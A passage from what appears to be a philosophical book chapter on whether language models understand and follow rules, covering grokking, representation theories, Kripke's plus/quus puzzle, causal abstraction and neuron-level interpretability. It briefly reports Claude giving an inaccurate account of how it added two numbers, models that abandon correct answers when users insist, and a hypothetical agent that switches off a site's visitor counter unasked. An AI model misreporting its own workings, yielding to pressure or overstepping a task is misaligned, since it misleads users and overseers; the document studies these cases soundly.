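Principled understanding is the top level of the hierarchy. A system has it when it stops relying on separate facts and uses the rule that connects them. Nanda and colleagues, also in 2023, observed a network make this change. They trained it on addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 positions. 55 + 71 is 126, which goes once round the clock and lands on 13. They used part of the addition table for training and kept the rest as a test.

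The network soon got every training example right but still did badly on the test. After about 10,000 passes through the same examples, its test score rose to nearly 100%, a late jump that researchers call *grokking*. The jump happened only when training included a penalty for large weights, which favours simple solutions over long lists of stored answers. The team switched off different parts of the network at different times and found that a general method had been forming alongside the memorised answers before the jump. The test score rose when the penalty removed those answers.

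A clock with 12 positions is enough to show how the method works. Take 9 + 5. The network turns each number into an angle. Twelve steps make a full circle, so each step is 30°, which puts 9 at 270° and 5 at 150°. It represents each angle by its cosine and sine and combines them with two formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

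sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

The point with these coordinates lies at 60°, the position of 2, which is 9 + 5 on a clock. The network doesn't have to subtract 12, because 420° and 60° are the same place on a circle.

It then scores every possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours score only slightly less, at 0.87. The network separates them more clearly by also doing the sum on circles that turn faster. On a circle that turns twice as fast, each step is 60°.

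| Possible answer | Score on the first circle | Score on the faster circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1.37 |
| 8 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The faster circle separates 2 from its neighbours but can't tell it from 8, which is half a clock away. The first circle rules out 8. Together they give 2 a clear lead. In general, for a clock with P positions and circles of speed k, the score is

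score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / P)

The network that Nanda's team studied used five speeds with P = 113.

A table of stored answers could not have handled the sums that the researchers held out of training, and the team confirmed the method by changing parts of the network and watching the effects. So this is a clear case of a network that moved from memorising to using a principle. That doesn't settle whether the network *understands* modular addition. It can't work out what day of the week it will be in a hundred days, although that is a modular addition problem, and it invites comparison with a pocket calculator. Beckmann and Queloz can point out that the network learned its method, whereas engineers build a calculator's method into it. But if understanding depends on the structure that a system has and uses, how the system acquired that structure shouldn't matter.

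The network was also tiny and did nothing else. In 2025 Kantamneni and Tegmark reported that full-sized language models also use trigonometry for ordinary addition, along with other methods. Another group found that Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line of text by rotating its representation of the number of characters written against its representation of the maximum line length. Large models therefore contain at least some compact methods of this kind.

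All these methods took shape during training and then stayed fixed. Beckmann and Queloz call this *crystallised* understanding and distinguish it from *fluid* understanding, the ability to find a new principle while working on a new problem. They judged models weak at fluid understanding, based on visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. Newer models may do better on such puzzles, but a higher score wouldn't by itself show which mechanisms produced it.

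### Correlation, use and function

The second premise of the argument refers to representations, and philosophers disagree about what makes an internal state a representation. Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from the main theories of representation and argue that language models meet all of them to some degree.

| Condition | What it requires | An example of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
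| Information | The state goes along with some fact about the world | Probes can read the Othello board from the network's activity |
| Causal power | The state affects what the system does | Changing the internal board changes the moves |
| Reasoning | The state's effects resemble ordinary reasoning | Othello-GPT copes with new boards, and even with boards no legal game could reach |
| Structure | Relations among the states mirror relations among the things they represent | Probes can recover a rough world map from the activity of the model Llama-2 on place names |
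| Selection | Something like evolution favoured the state because of what it does | Training keeps the weights that reduce prediction errors |

An ordinary car shows how the first, second and last of these differ, though they are easy to confuse. Tyre wear goes along with the distance travelled, but nothing in the car uses it. A stone stuck under the accelerator pedal affects the speed, but it isn't there for controlling the speed. A broken fuel gauge is for showing the fuel level, although its needle no longer goes along with it.

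A probe can show that a language model's internal states correlate with a feature of the text, as it did with singular and plural subjects, and an intervention can show that the model uses this information. Neither finding settles whether a state that carries the information "plural" would be *wrong* if it occurred with a singular subject. We can call it wrong only if there is a standard it fails to meet, as there is for the broken gauge.

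According to one family of theories, whether an internal state is correct or mistaken depends on its history. Toads have perceptual states that occur in response to small, dark, moving things, and toads survived because these states helped them catch flies. Helping to catch flies is therefore the states' function, and a toad that snaps at a pebble has made a mistake. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training gives functions to a language model's internal states, as natural selection did to the toad's. They don't think it matters that mutations are random and training adjustments are not, because either process can explain why a state exists by what it does.

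Training selects for good predictions, not for truth, so one could object that a feature's only function is to make certain words more likely. But evolution selected the toad's states only because they helped toads survive, and they helped by keeping track of flies. A feature may likewise help to predict text by keeping track of bridges. The objection is stronger when the text is unreliable, because if many people write the same false thing about a bridge, a state that reproduces their mistake is doing what training selected it for.

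Some of the evidence for the structural condition is weaker than it looks, because it comes from behaviour. In 2022 Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, which had only ever processed text, a few examples that matched names for shades of red with the numbers computers use for colours. GPT-3 could then work out numbers for shades of blue. The researchers repeated the test with the colour scale rotated, to make sure that GPT-3 wasn't reciting a table from the internet. This suggests an internal map of the colours, but the map is inferred from GPT-3's answers, whereas the Llama-2 map came from the network's own activity. Blockhead should make us cautious about inferences from answers.

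Goldstein and Levinstein accept that a robot vacuum cleaner meets, to some degree, some of the conditions for representation. They think language models meet them to a higher degree and that there may be no exact point at which representation begins. They also treat representation as only part of what belief requires. A reader could therefore accept their whole argument that models have internal representations without accepting that models understand.

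### One stored fact or many stored answers

In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) asks what it would take for a model to know an ordinary fact, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. A traditional program can know this *explicitly*, by storing the sentence in a database. At the other extreme, a system's answers may merely *conform* to the fact, as Blockhead's would. Budding argues that language models can have something in between, which the philosopher Martin Davies (1990) called *tacit knowledge*.

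Suppose a model completes both "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" with "Paris". It might have a separate link from each sentence to its answer, or both answers might depend on a single state inside the model, which Davies called a causal common factor. Both arrangements produce the same behaviour, but an intervention could distinguish them. Changing one of the separate links changes one answer, while changing the common factor should change all the answers about the Eiffel Tower and leave those about the Brandenburg Gate as they were.

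Davies set two further conditions. The inputs and outputs must mean something, which is easy to grant for sentences. And inputs with related meanings must share some property that sends them to the same common factor. Davies thought neural networks would fail the second condition, because a network's activity for "coffee" is different in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding requires only that the patterns be similar, and argues that this serves the same purpose. That seems reasonable, since the condition was meant to get related sentences to the same common factor.

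Budding relies on a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited the weights of a model called GPT-J, for instance to make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edits mostly carried over to rephrased questions and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged, as we would expect from a common factor. But when Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the work in 2023, they found that edits in other parts of the network did about as well as edits where the fact was supposed to be stored. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the researchers found where the model stores the fact.

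Budding calls the evidence preliminary and leaves open whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge in a fuller sense. The model may also store something less than a fact. Berglund and colleagues reported in 2024 that models which could handle a statement of the form "A is B" often failed with "B is A". For a person who has grasped the connection, these are usually the same piece of knowledge. A model could have a common factor for every sentence that starts from A and nothing that helps it start from B.

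### Shortcuts and principles side by side

When researchers find a compact mechanism, they usually find others alongside it. Othello-GPT has its internal board, but Lin and colleagues found in 2024 that it also uses many narrow rules, such as one that updates certain squares only when someone plays A4 and particular neighbouring squares are full. Other parts of the model track how far the game has gone and favour moves that are common at that stage, such as moves at the edge. Nanda's team had already noticed that the model seemed to use its internal board less near the end of a game, when cruder rules are good enough.

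Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms. They compare a language model's output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and seldom consult one another. People's limited memory pushes them towards general principles. A large language model can store the principle along with several rules of thumb and a stock of memorised answers, and training puts little pressure on it to discard any of them.

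Two groups reported in 2025 that language models have a circuit that follows the logical form of an argument regardless of its subject. But other mechanisms respond to the content. The models were more willing to accept that all apples are fruits, because all apples are edible fruits and all edible fruits are fruits, than to accept a valid argument that leads from apples through vegetation to institutions. Part of the network had processed the form correctly, but the implausible content overrode its effect on the models' judgment.

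A mixture like this would also explain why models sometimes fail at a slightly changed version of a task they seemed to have mastered. In a logic puzzle known as Cheryl's birthday, two people work out a date from what each knows and doesn't know. GPT-4o and models of similar quality could not solve simple variants of it. Newer models may well solve them, but as Millière and Buckner explain, a sceptic can take such failures as a sign that models in general do well on tasks that resemble their training examples and badly elsewhere, because they fill the gaps between examples without learning the structure of the task.

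The sceptic's claim doesn't hold for everything models do, because they sometimes learn something more general than their examples require. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which researchers trained models only on text where every verb stood right next to its subject. The models still got the verb right when many words came between the two. The modular-addition network is another example. But the sceptic is right that we can't tell from a good score which tasks models learn this way.

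Researchers can sometimes separate a model's memorised mechanisms from its general ones. In 2025 Merullo and colleagues distinguished weights that affect the model's performance on many different inputs from weights that matter only for a few. When they removed the weights that matter only for a few, the model largely lost its ability to recite passages word for word and to answer factual questions from memory, but it kept most of its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text it was given. This suggests that the difference between memorised and general mechanisms exists inside the network and is not just two ways of describing its behaviour.

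Beckmann and Queloz conclude that we should ask which mechanisms a given model uses for a given task, rather than whether language models as a class understand. A model that recites or uses a shallow shortcut doesn't understand, however good its answer, but they think we may say that it does when it relies on a structure that unifies the cases.

No one can yet answer that question for most of what current models do, and the clearest results involve a board game and a clock. Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow.

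The conclusion also leaves a hard case, which may be the usual one, where a principle and several shortcuts contribute to the same answer. Using shortcuts doesn't in itself disqualify a model, because people use them all the time. A student who knows what makes an argument valid may reject a valid argument because its conclusion is silly. We still say she understands validity, mainly because she can notice the mistake and let the rule override her first reaction. Beckmann and Queloz think language models largely lack this ability to override a shortcut, although they report early signs of it, such as features that track how confident a model is in its answer. So to settle whether the model understood the objection about 30,031, Ana and Tom would need to find a circuit that compares the factors with the student's list, and check whether it determines the answer when a remembered textbook reply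 conflicts with it.

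## Whether internal facts determine which rule a system follows

Suppose Ana and Tom find a circuit in the model that seems to compare the factors of 30,031 with the student's list of primes, and they have watched it work on a few hundred examples. The circuit may compare factors with lists of any length, or it may do so only for lists of up to fifty primes and do something else with longer ones. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke used a puzzle of this kind to argue that no fact about a person, inside the head or outside it, determines which rule that person is following. Kripke presented this as Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, though few scholars think Wittgenstein held the view Kripke reached. Interpretability researchers have since proved a result about neural networks that looks very similar to Kripke's claim.

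### Plus and quus

Imagine that you have never added a number as large as 57. (There is certainly some size of number that you have never added, so it does no harm to make the limit small.) Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you say 125. A sceptic replies that if you want to go on using "plus" as you always have, you should say 5. According to the sceptic, what you have always meant by "plus" is a function called *quus*:

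x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

The sceptic agrees with you that 68 plus 57 is 125 and that 68 quus 57 is 5, and disputes only whether you meant plus or quus. The suggestion that you meant quus is obviously crazy, but if it is false, some fact about you must make it false. Kripke wants a fact that picks out addition and also shows why, given what you meant, you *ought* to say 125.

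Your past answers don't determine which function you meant, because every sum you have done fits both. Nor does the method you learned, which was to count out two heaps, push them together and count the result. You have counted only a limited number of heaps. Perhaps by "count" you meant *quount*, which is the same as counting except that the answer is 5 for any heap made by joining two heaps when at least one of them had 57 or more things in it. Any rule you cite to explain the first rule can be reinterpreted in the same way. A special feeling whenever you added wouldn't help either, because it wouldn't determine what you should answer for 68 and 57.

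Kripke argues that the sceptic can't be answered by pointing out that addition is simpler than quus, though many people think this settles the matter. Simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses when there is a fact to discover, as when a detective is working out who broke a window. The sceptic claims that there is no fact about which function someone meant by "plus", and preferring the simpler hypothesis can't create one.

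A better answer appeals to your dispositions, or what you would say if asked. Salt is soluble even while it sits in the packet, and you may likewise have been disposed to answer 125 long before the question came up. Kripke objects that your dispositions don't cover every sum, since some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them. Your dispositions also include your mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry is disposed to give wrong answers, but if what they mean is just what they are disposed to say, those answers are correct for some other function. A defender can restrict the claim to what you would say if you made no mistakes, but a mistake here is a departure from addition, so the restriction assumes that addition was the rule.

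### Why a machine doesn't answer the sceptic

Internal facts seem to determine which rule a machine follows better than they determine which rule a person follows. You could build an adding machine, point to it and say that you mean whatever function it computes. Kripke took this proposal seriously, and his reply to it is the part of his argument that matters most for AI.

If the answer relies on the machine's program, the sceptic will reinterpret the program's symbols. If it relies on the physical machine, the machine is finite and can give answers only up to a certain size. It can also break. Gears slip and wires melt, and then the machine prints 5. The machine's physics doesn't determine which of its movements are breakdowns, so physics alone can't justify our wish to disregard the broken machine as evidence of which function you meant. Whether melting is a fault depends on what the machine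 is for. A designer who knew exactly when the wires would melt might have built the machine to compute quus, and for that designer the melting would not be a fault.

A language model is a clearer case than Kripke's machine in one respect, because its weights are numbers, which can't melt as a machine's parts can. Together with the procedure for using them, the weights define one exact mathematical function, so there is a fact about which function the model computes. The chips that run the model can fail, but then we can compare their output with that function's. However, the function includes every wrong answer the model would ever give, so the model can't make a mistake relative to it. We must therefore have a different function in mind when we say that the model got a sum wrong.

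### The community solution and its critics

Kripke gave what he called a *sceptical solution*, modelled on David Hume's treatment of causes. He accepted that no fact makes it true that you mean addition, and asked instead when people are entitled to say that you do. A teacher says a child has learned to add once the child's answers agree with the teacher's often enough and the wrong ones are ordinary slips rather than bizarre answers like 5. Saying this is useful because a shopkeeper who hears that the child can add will trust her to check the change. None of this makes sense for a person considered entirely alone, and Kripke thought this was already the conclusion of the private language argument. If we say that Robinson Crusoe follows rules on his island, we are applying our community's tests to him.

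Simon Blackburn argued in 1984 that the community is no better off than the individual. It too has done only finitely many sums, so the sceptic can ask whether *we* have meant quus all along. If the community can ignore that question because its members agree, one person should be able to ignore it because her answers on Monday agree with her answers on Friday. Blackburn also thought Kripke had given up on dispositions too early. You are disposed to give some wrong answers, but also to take them back when you check, so a mistake might be an answer you would withdraw.

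In 1989 Paul Boghossian objected that if the right answer were the one the community would give, shared mistakes would count as correct. On a dark night, nearly everyone might call a certain horsey-looking cow a horse, and on that view it would be a horse. This objection counts against a cruder theory than Kripke's, because Kripke expressly denied that the right answer is whatever most people would say. Another of Boghossian's objections does apply to Kripke. Whether a sentence states a fact depends on what it means, so if there are no facts about meaning, it is hard to see how any sentence could state a fact, including the sentence "There are no facts about meaning."

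John McDowell traced the paradox to the assumption that you understand a rule by putting an interpretation on it. Any interpretation can be reinterpreted, so no interpretation could settle what the rule requires. McDowell thought Wittgenstein had rejected this assumption, because in the same passage that states the paradox, Wittgenstein says there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation. On McDowell's view, someone brought up to add just sees that 125 is the right answer to 68 + 57. He also objected that if we replace correctness with agreement, people can be in step or out of step with one another, but there is nothing for them to be right about.

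Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker agreed that the sceptic had invented the gap between a rule and its results. They argued that knowing what addition is includes knowing that 68 plus 57 is 125, and that anyone who thinks 5 might accord with the rule hasn't understood which rule it is. On their view, nobody needs a community to connect the rule with its result. They thought a rule requires a regular practice, but that a solitary person could have such a practice.

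These replies are more convincing than the sceptical solution, though McDowell, like Baker and Hacker, refuses to meet the sceptic's demand. They also leave room for a whole community to be wrong. Suppose everyone in a village does sums from a printed table that gives 68 + 57 as 115. The villagers are wrong, because if they combined heaps of 68 and 57 apples and counted them, they would get 125, and they treat counting apples and reading the table as two ways of finding the same thing. Their own practice contains a check that would expose the mistake, even if nobody ever carries it out. If every technique they had gave 115, and they were happy with that result, it would be less clear that they were adding incorrectly rather than doing something other than addition.

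### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it has to answer immediately. The model used two parallel paths. One estimated the approximate total. The other used features that respond when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and determined that the total ends in 5. If the first path narrowed the total to the range 88 to 97, for example, only 95 would fit both results. Some of the same last-digit features were also active in quite different texts, such as a citation in which the model had to supply the year from the journal's volume number.

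When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. The network had not computed the answer this way. The researchers suggested that the model had learned to explain sums from explanations written by people, but had to find its own way of doing them.

If asking which rule Claude follows means asking what method it used, the tracing gives us the answer. Claude used the two paths and didn't carry, which we couldn't have learned from the conversation or the list of correct sums. But both methods are ways of adding, and they lead to the same total. An accountant who turns 59 into 60 and subtracts one at the end is also adding, and she can still cite the carrying method if asked to justify the result.

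Kripke's question is different, because plus and quus give different totals. It arises in practice if a model gets short sums right but starts to make errors as the numbers get longer. Its answers then exactly match a function that, much like quus, agrees with addition for small numbers and departs from it for large ones. We say that the model is adding and making mistakes, not that it has mastered this odd function. The circuit would explain why the answers depart from addition at that length, perhaps because the rough path becomes too imprecise, but it wouldn't establish that they are wrong.

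If the model works through a long sum on the page, finds a different total and takes back its first answer, Blackburn's suggestion gives us some reason to say that addition was its standard all along. But the model has to be selective about which answers it takes back. Some models give way to almost any objection, and if a model would also take back 125 because a user insisted on 5, its corrections don't show that addition is its standard.

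### Many explanations of one small network

All this assumed that the researchers had identified Claude's method correctly, and that there was only one method to identify. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested the second assumption on networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute "exclusive or", whose output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. (A neuron is a unit that outputs one number.) There are several ways to build this function from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true.

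One way to explain such a network is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues switched off every possible combination of parts and found 85 circuits that each computed the function perfectly without the rest of the network. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical step, such as AND or OR, that fit its activity. They found 45,543 interpretations in all, an average of about 536 per circuit.

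Another way is to choose an algorithm and look for it in the network. The researchers tested two algorithms by intervention, and both passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements. These explanations compete because they differ on which steps the network takes or where it takes them.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to about 910,000. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of readings, presumably because the network had less spare capacity, but didn't remove the problem. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one either, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that we should dismiss a candidate because it uses one more neuron than its rival.

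Nobody knows how far this carries over to language models. Exclusive or has only four input combinations, so there are almost no new cases on which two explanations could make different predictions. A model that adds numbers in sums, citations and tables gives researchers many more chances to rule explanations out. Still, as Méloux and colleagues say, anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should show why.

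### Matching any network to any algorithm

The test that both algorithms passed is based on *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if you can translate the network's states into the algorithm's states so that a change in the network has the same effect as the matching change in the algorithm.

The text "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this records whether the giver was named first or second, then names the other person. Here the record is "second". In "Ben and Ana found a map. Ben gave it to", the record is "first". If you copy "first" from the algorithm's run on Ben's text into its run on Juana's, its answer changes from "Juana" to "Kristi". Researchers then copy the matching part of the network's activity from its run on Ben's text into its run on Juana's. If the network's answer also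 changes to "Kristi", it passes the test. The share of such tests that it passes is its *interchange-intervention accuracy*.

The difficulty is to say which part of the activity matches. The network may spread the record over many neurons, so researchers use a reversible map, φ, which turns the activity h into a new list of numbers, one part of which stands for the record. They replace that part with its counterpart from the other run and translate back:

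h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with the record replaced)

Most researchers allow only linear maps, which here do little more than rotate the space of possible activity, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, if φ can be any reversible map, then *every* algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of *every* network that solves it.

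The proof works because the map can be arbitrarily complex. Sutter and colleagues assume that no two inputs produce exactly the same activity at any layer, so the activity identifies the input. The map can therefore convert each activity into the record the algorithm should have for that input, and put that record in its own slot. When the researchers swap the contents of the slot, the inverse map has to turn the result into some activity for the network. It can be defined to produce an activity that makes the later layers give whatever answer the algorithm requires. Such an activity always exists, because the proof also assumes that every possible answer can be produced from every layer. The remaining assumptions are that the possible inputs could be put in a numbered list, as texts can, that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that the network solves the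 task.

One algorithm for addition first computes x quus y and then, if either number is 57 or more, discards the result and computes x + y. Given the theorem's assumptions, a network that adds correctly counts as running this algorithm under some map. Under that map, when the sum is 125, the network's middle layer stores a 5 before the network outputs 125.

Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps in practice. They used language models of various sizes whose weights were still random, so the models couldn't do the task with the names. The theorem doesn't cover these models, since it assumes that the network solves the task. A powerful enough map still reached 100% accuracy, evidently because it had learned to do the task itself.

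John Searle made a similar argument in 1992. He claimed that the wall behind him was running a word processor, because some pattern of molecules in it could be matched to the program's steps. David Chalmers and others replied that a real implementation must also have the right causal structure, so that the system would have done something else if its states had been different. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard treat Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a stronger version of Searle's argument, because the matching survives interventions and so meets the requirement that was supposed to rule out the wall.

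### Which maps to allow

The obvious response is to forbid the complicated maps and allow only linear ones. A network's layers largely work by computing weighted sums, so the next layer can easily use any information that a linear map can extract. Researchers have traced many tasks in language models with linear maps, and Geiger and colleagues know of no case where a large pretrained language model has stored a variable in a way that linear maps can't detect. But small networks sometimes do this. One that learned to repeat sequences of symbols used the direction of its activity to record each symbol's identity and the size of that activity to record the symbol's position. Researchers who assume that all information is stored linearly may therefore miss some of it.

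Another response is to allow complicated maps but give more weight to simple ones. Results from different stages of training give this some support. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, an eight-layer map worked almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps of one or two layers worked perfectly only later in training, and a linear map came close only in the fully trained model, roughly in step with the model's own success at the task. Training had changed the network so that a simple map could find the algorithm, and a test with the eight-layer map alone would have missed this change. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to take this as support for linear maps but admitted that they couldn't justify doing so formally. They also found that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, which suggests that these maps were performing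 part of the computation themselves.

New inputs are a stricter test. The maps worked on new sentences but failed when Sutter and colleagues trained them on one set of names and tested them on another. A map that only looks things up has no entry for a name it wasn't trained on. Geiger and colleagues make success with new cases central to their reply, and they use two circuits that anyone can check by hand. The task is to say whether two pairs of pictures are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. One circuit checks whether each pair matches and compares the results. The other checks the left pair and separately works out the final answer from all four pictures in one step. Nothing in it records whether the right pair matches, but you can calculate this from its two results, which are the same exactly when the right pair matches. With a permissive enough map, the second circuit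 therefore runs the pair-by-pair algorithm too.

Geiger and colleagues accept this consequence. They think the claim is true in a thin sense of "implements", because the map shows how to control the circuit, but they deny that it explains much. If a child solves the task pair by pair with shapes and faces, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we can expect her to cope when arrows replace the faces, because the final comparison stays the same. We don't have that reason to expect the same of a child who works out the answer from all four pictures at once. They cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would do on altered versions of a task.

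This is a good reply, and it makes the claim that Claude adds by two paths testable, because the claim predicts which sums Claude will get wrong and where else its last-digit features will turn up. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and argue that a trained network contains one ideal explanation of its own behaviour, made of the structures it has learned. But their layer-by-layer test of an explanation again requires a map to determine what activity the explanation implies.

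### Are neurons the right units?

The choice of map would be easier if networks divided naturally into parts. Most researchers had given up on neurons, the obvious candidates, because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In a well-known image model, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Researchers therefore began training sparse autoencoders to extract features.

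In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a misreading. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, co-wrote the paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects pointed, V-shaped outlines, because it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activity the other way. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. Many of the apparent mixtures had grown by small steps during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

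Other researchers produced evidence on both sides. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, examined what each neuron contributes to the output rather than what activates it. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reported that only a few neurons matter for any one token. But inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, noted that those figures all came from one model and tested 23 others. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. So an explanation in terms of neurons may get longer as models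 grow, even if each neuron is easy to describe.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata is too generous about what counts as a single meaning. Cammarata concedes that the 90% figure depends partly on how meanings are counted. One of the neurons that Shone and Dunlap describe helps the model write "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer. You could count this as one function, writing "John", or as two. Quus raises the same difficulty. It looks like two rules joined together because we describe it in terms of addition. In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that our simple categories can look just as contrived when described by someone who starts with different basic words.

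"V-shaped outline" is still a better description than "cat face or car front" because it correctly predicts the flames and the foxes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports Nanda's further worry that knowing something about what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, since the neuron may play another role in combination with others.

Even if neurons were the right units for explaining a system, the explanations wouldn't be unique. Méloux and colleagues assigned each logical step to a single neuron and still found about 536 interpretations of each circuit, so they couldn't determine which algorithm it was running.

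### Simplicity and correctness

Sutter and colleagues' theorem concerns different methods of reaching the same answers, whereas Kripke's sceptic asks which answers are correct, so the theorem doesn't prove Kripke right, even about machines. It can't show that a network that answers 125 computes quus. The theorem also requires that the maps be unrestricted, and the experiments show that trained and untrained networks differ in how simple a map can be and still work. Finally, anyone who proves a theorem assumes that words like "function" and "every" have a definite meaning, which the sceptic denies.

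The formal results do establish a narrower point, that the claim "this network runs that algorithm" is incomplete until someone says which maps are allowed. They also show that a perfect score on interventions is weak evidence if the map was powerful enough to do the task by itself. When researchers report finding an algorithm inside a model, readers should want to know what kind of map they used and whether it worked on cases they hadn't trained it on.

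Kripke objected to using simplicity to decide what someone means, because he thought there was no fact for the rival hypotheses to be about. Simplicity is a better guide to questions about method, because there is a fact about what a network's later layers respond to. If a simple map extracts the record of who gave the mango, later layers can probably use that record too, so a preference for simple maps can track how the network works.

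Mechanistic evidence can't tell us what a network is supposed to do. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that solves a picture-matching task, except that it treats one pair of different pictures as the same. A slightly longer algorithm, with the exception written in, describes this network perfectly, and by that algorithm the network made no mistake. To say, as we want to, that the network misrepresents the pair, we have to prefer the less accurate description, which leaves out the exception. We might prefer it because it is simpler, and in this case simplicity gives the right verdict.

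In other cases it gives the wrong one. A pocket calculator might have a fault that makes every total too high by one, so that it gives 126 for 68 + 57. The function x + y + 1 is simple, matches every output, and predicts the results of untried sums. By every standard in the replies to Sutter and colleagues, this is the algorithm the calculator runs. The calculator is still wrong every time, because people made it and bought it to add.

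With a language model, the standard might come from its training. Developers kept the weights that predicted text well, and most sums in the text were right, so one could say that the last-digit features are *for* adding, as a toad's perceptual states are for catching flies. But the training text contained only finitely many sums, and these also fit some function that differs from addition on other sums. Geiger and colleagues mention another possible source, the larger system, which may treat an answer as an error and tend to correct it. A model that checks its long sums in its written output does something similar. But the checking can also go wrong, and then we would need a reason to call *that* a mistake. For the calculator, what its makers and buyers wanted from it is enough to set the standard. Whether a model could have a standard of its own, and not just the one we hold it to, depends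 partly on whether it can aim at anything.

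## What it takes to attribute an intention

Suppose Ana asks an AI agent to make her website load faster. An agent here is a language model that can use tools, for example to edit files and run programs. The agent shrinks the photos, deletes some old code and switches off the visitor counter. The pages load faster, but a week later Ana discovers that she has no visitor figures. Did the agent intend to switch off the counter, and if so, did it also intend to leave her without figures?

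Intending is different from understanding. You can understand how a lock works without intending to open it, and a baby who grabs your glasses intends to have them but understands very little about them. Intending also takes more than behaviour that serves a goal. A heart keeps the blood moving, but nobody thinks it intends to. Wanting something isn't enough either, because an intention involves a commitment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains. You can want a second dessert very much without intending to order one.

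With language models we also have to separate intending from predicting, since developers first train them to predict. "I'm going to fail the exam" expresses a prediction if you say it because you haven't studied, but an intention if you say it because failing would get you out of medical school. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) distinguished the two by how people justify them. You support a prediction with evidence that something will happen, and an intention with a reason for making it happen.

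She also described a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If either list says "butter" and the basket contains margarine, there has been a mistake. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) explains that the shopper should then change what is in the basket, whereas the detective should change his list.

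During pretraining, a language model's predictions are like the detective's list, because when they don't match the text, the training algorithm changes the model, not the text. But that doesn't tell us what the finished system does. If Ana's agent has written "all photos under 200 kilobytes" in its plan and finds a 900-kilobyte photo, it may treat the plan like the shopper's list and shrink the photo. If it instead crossed out the line whenever a photo was too big, the plan would be more like a forecast that it keeps updating.

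### The question "Why?"

According to Anscombe, an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense in which the answer gives a reason for acting. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls this approach "strikingly social". It starts from something one person can ask another. Anscombe, who had studied with Wittgenstein and translated the *Philosophical Investigations*, denied that an extra feature accompanying an action makes it intentional.

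Anscombe's question "Why?" doesn't apply if you can truthfully answer "I didn't know I was doing that", or if you know what you are doing only because you noticed it, as you might notice that you are tapping your foot. It still applies if you answer "No particular reason", though she thought there would be no intentional actions if that were the only answer anyone ever gave.

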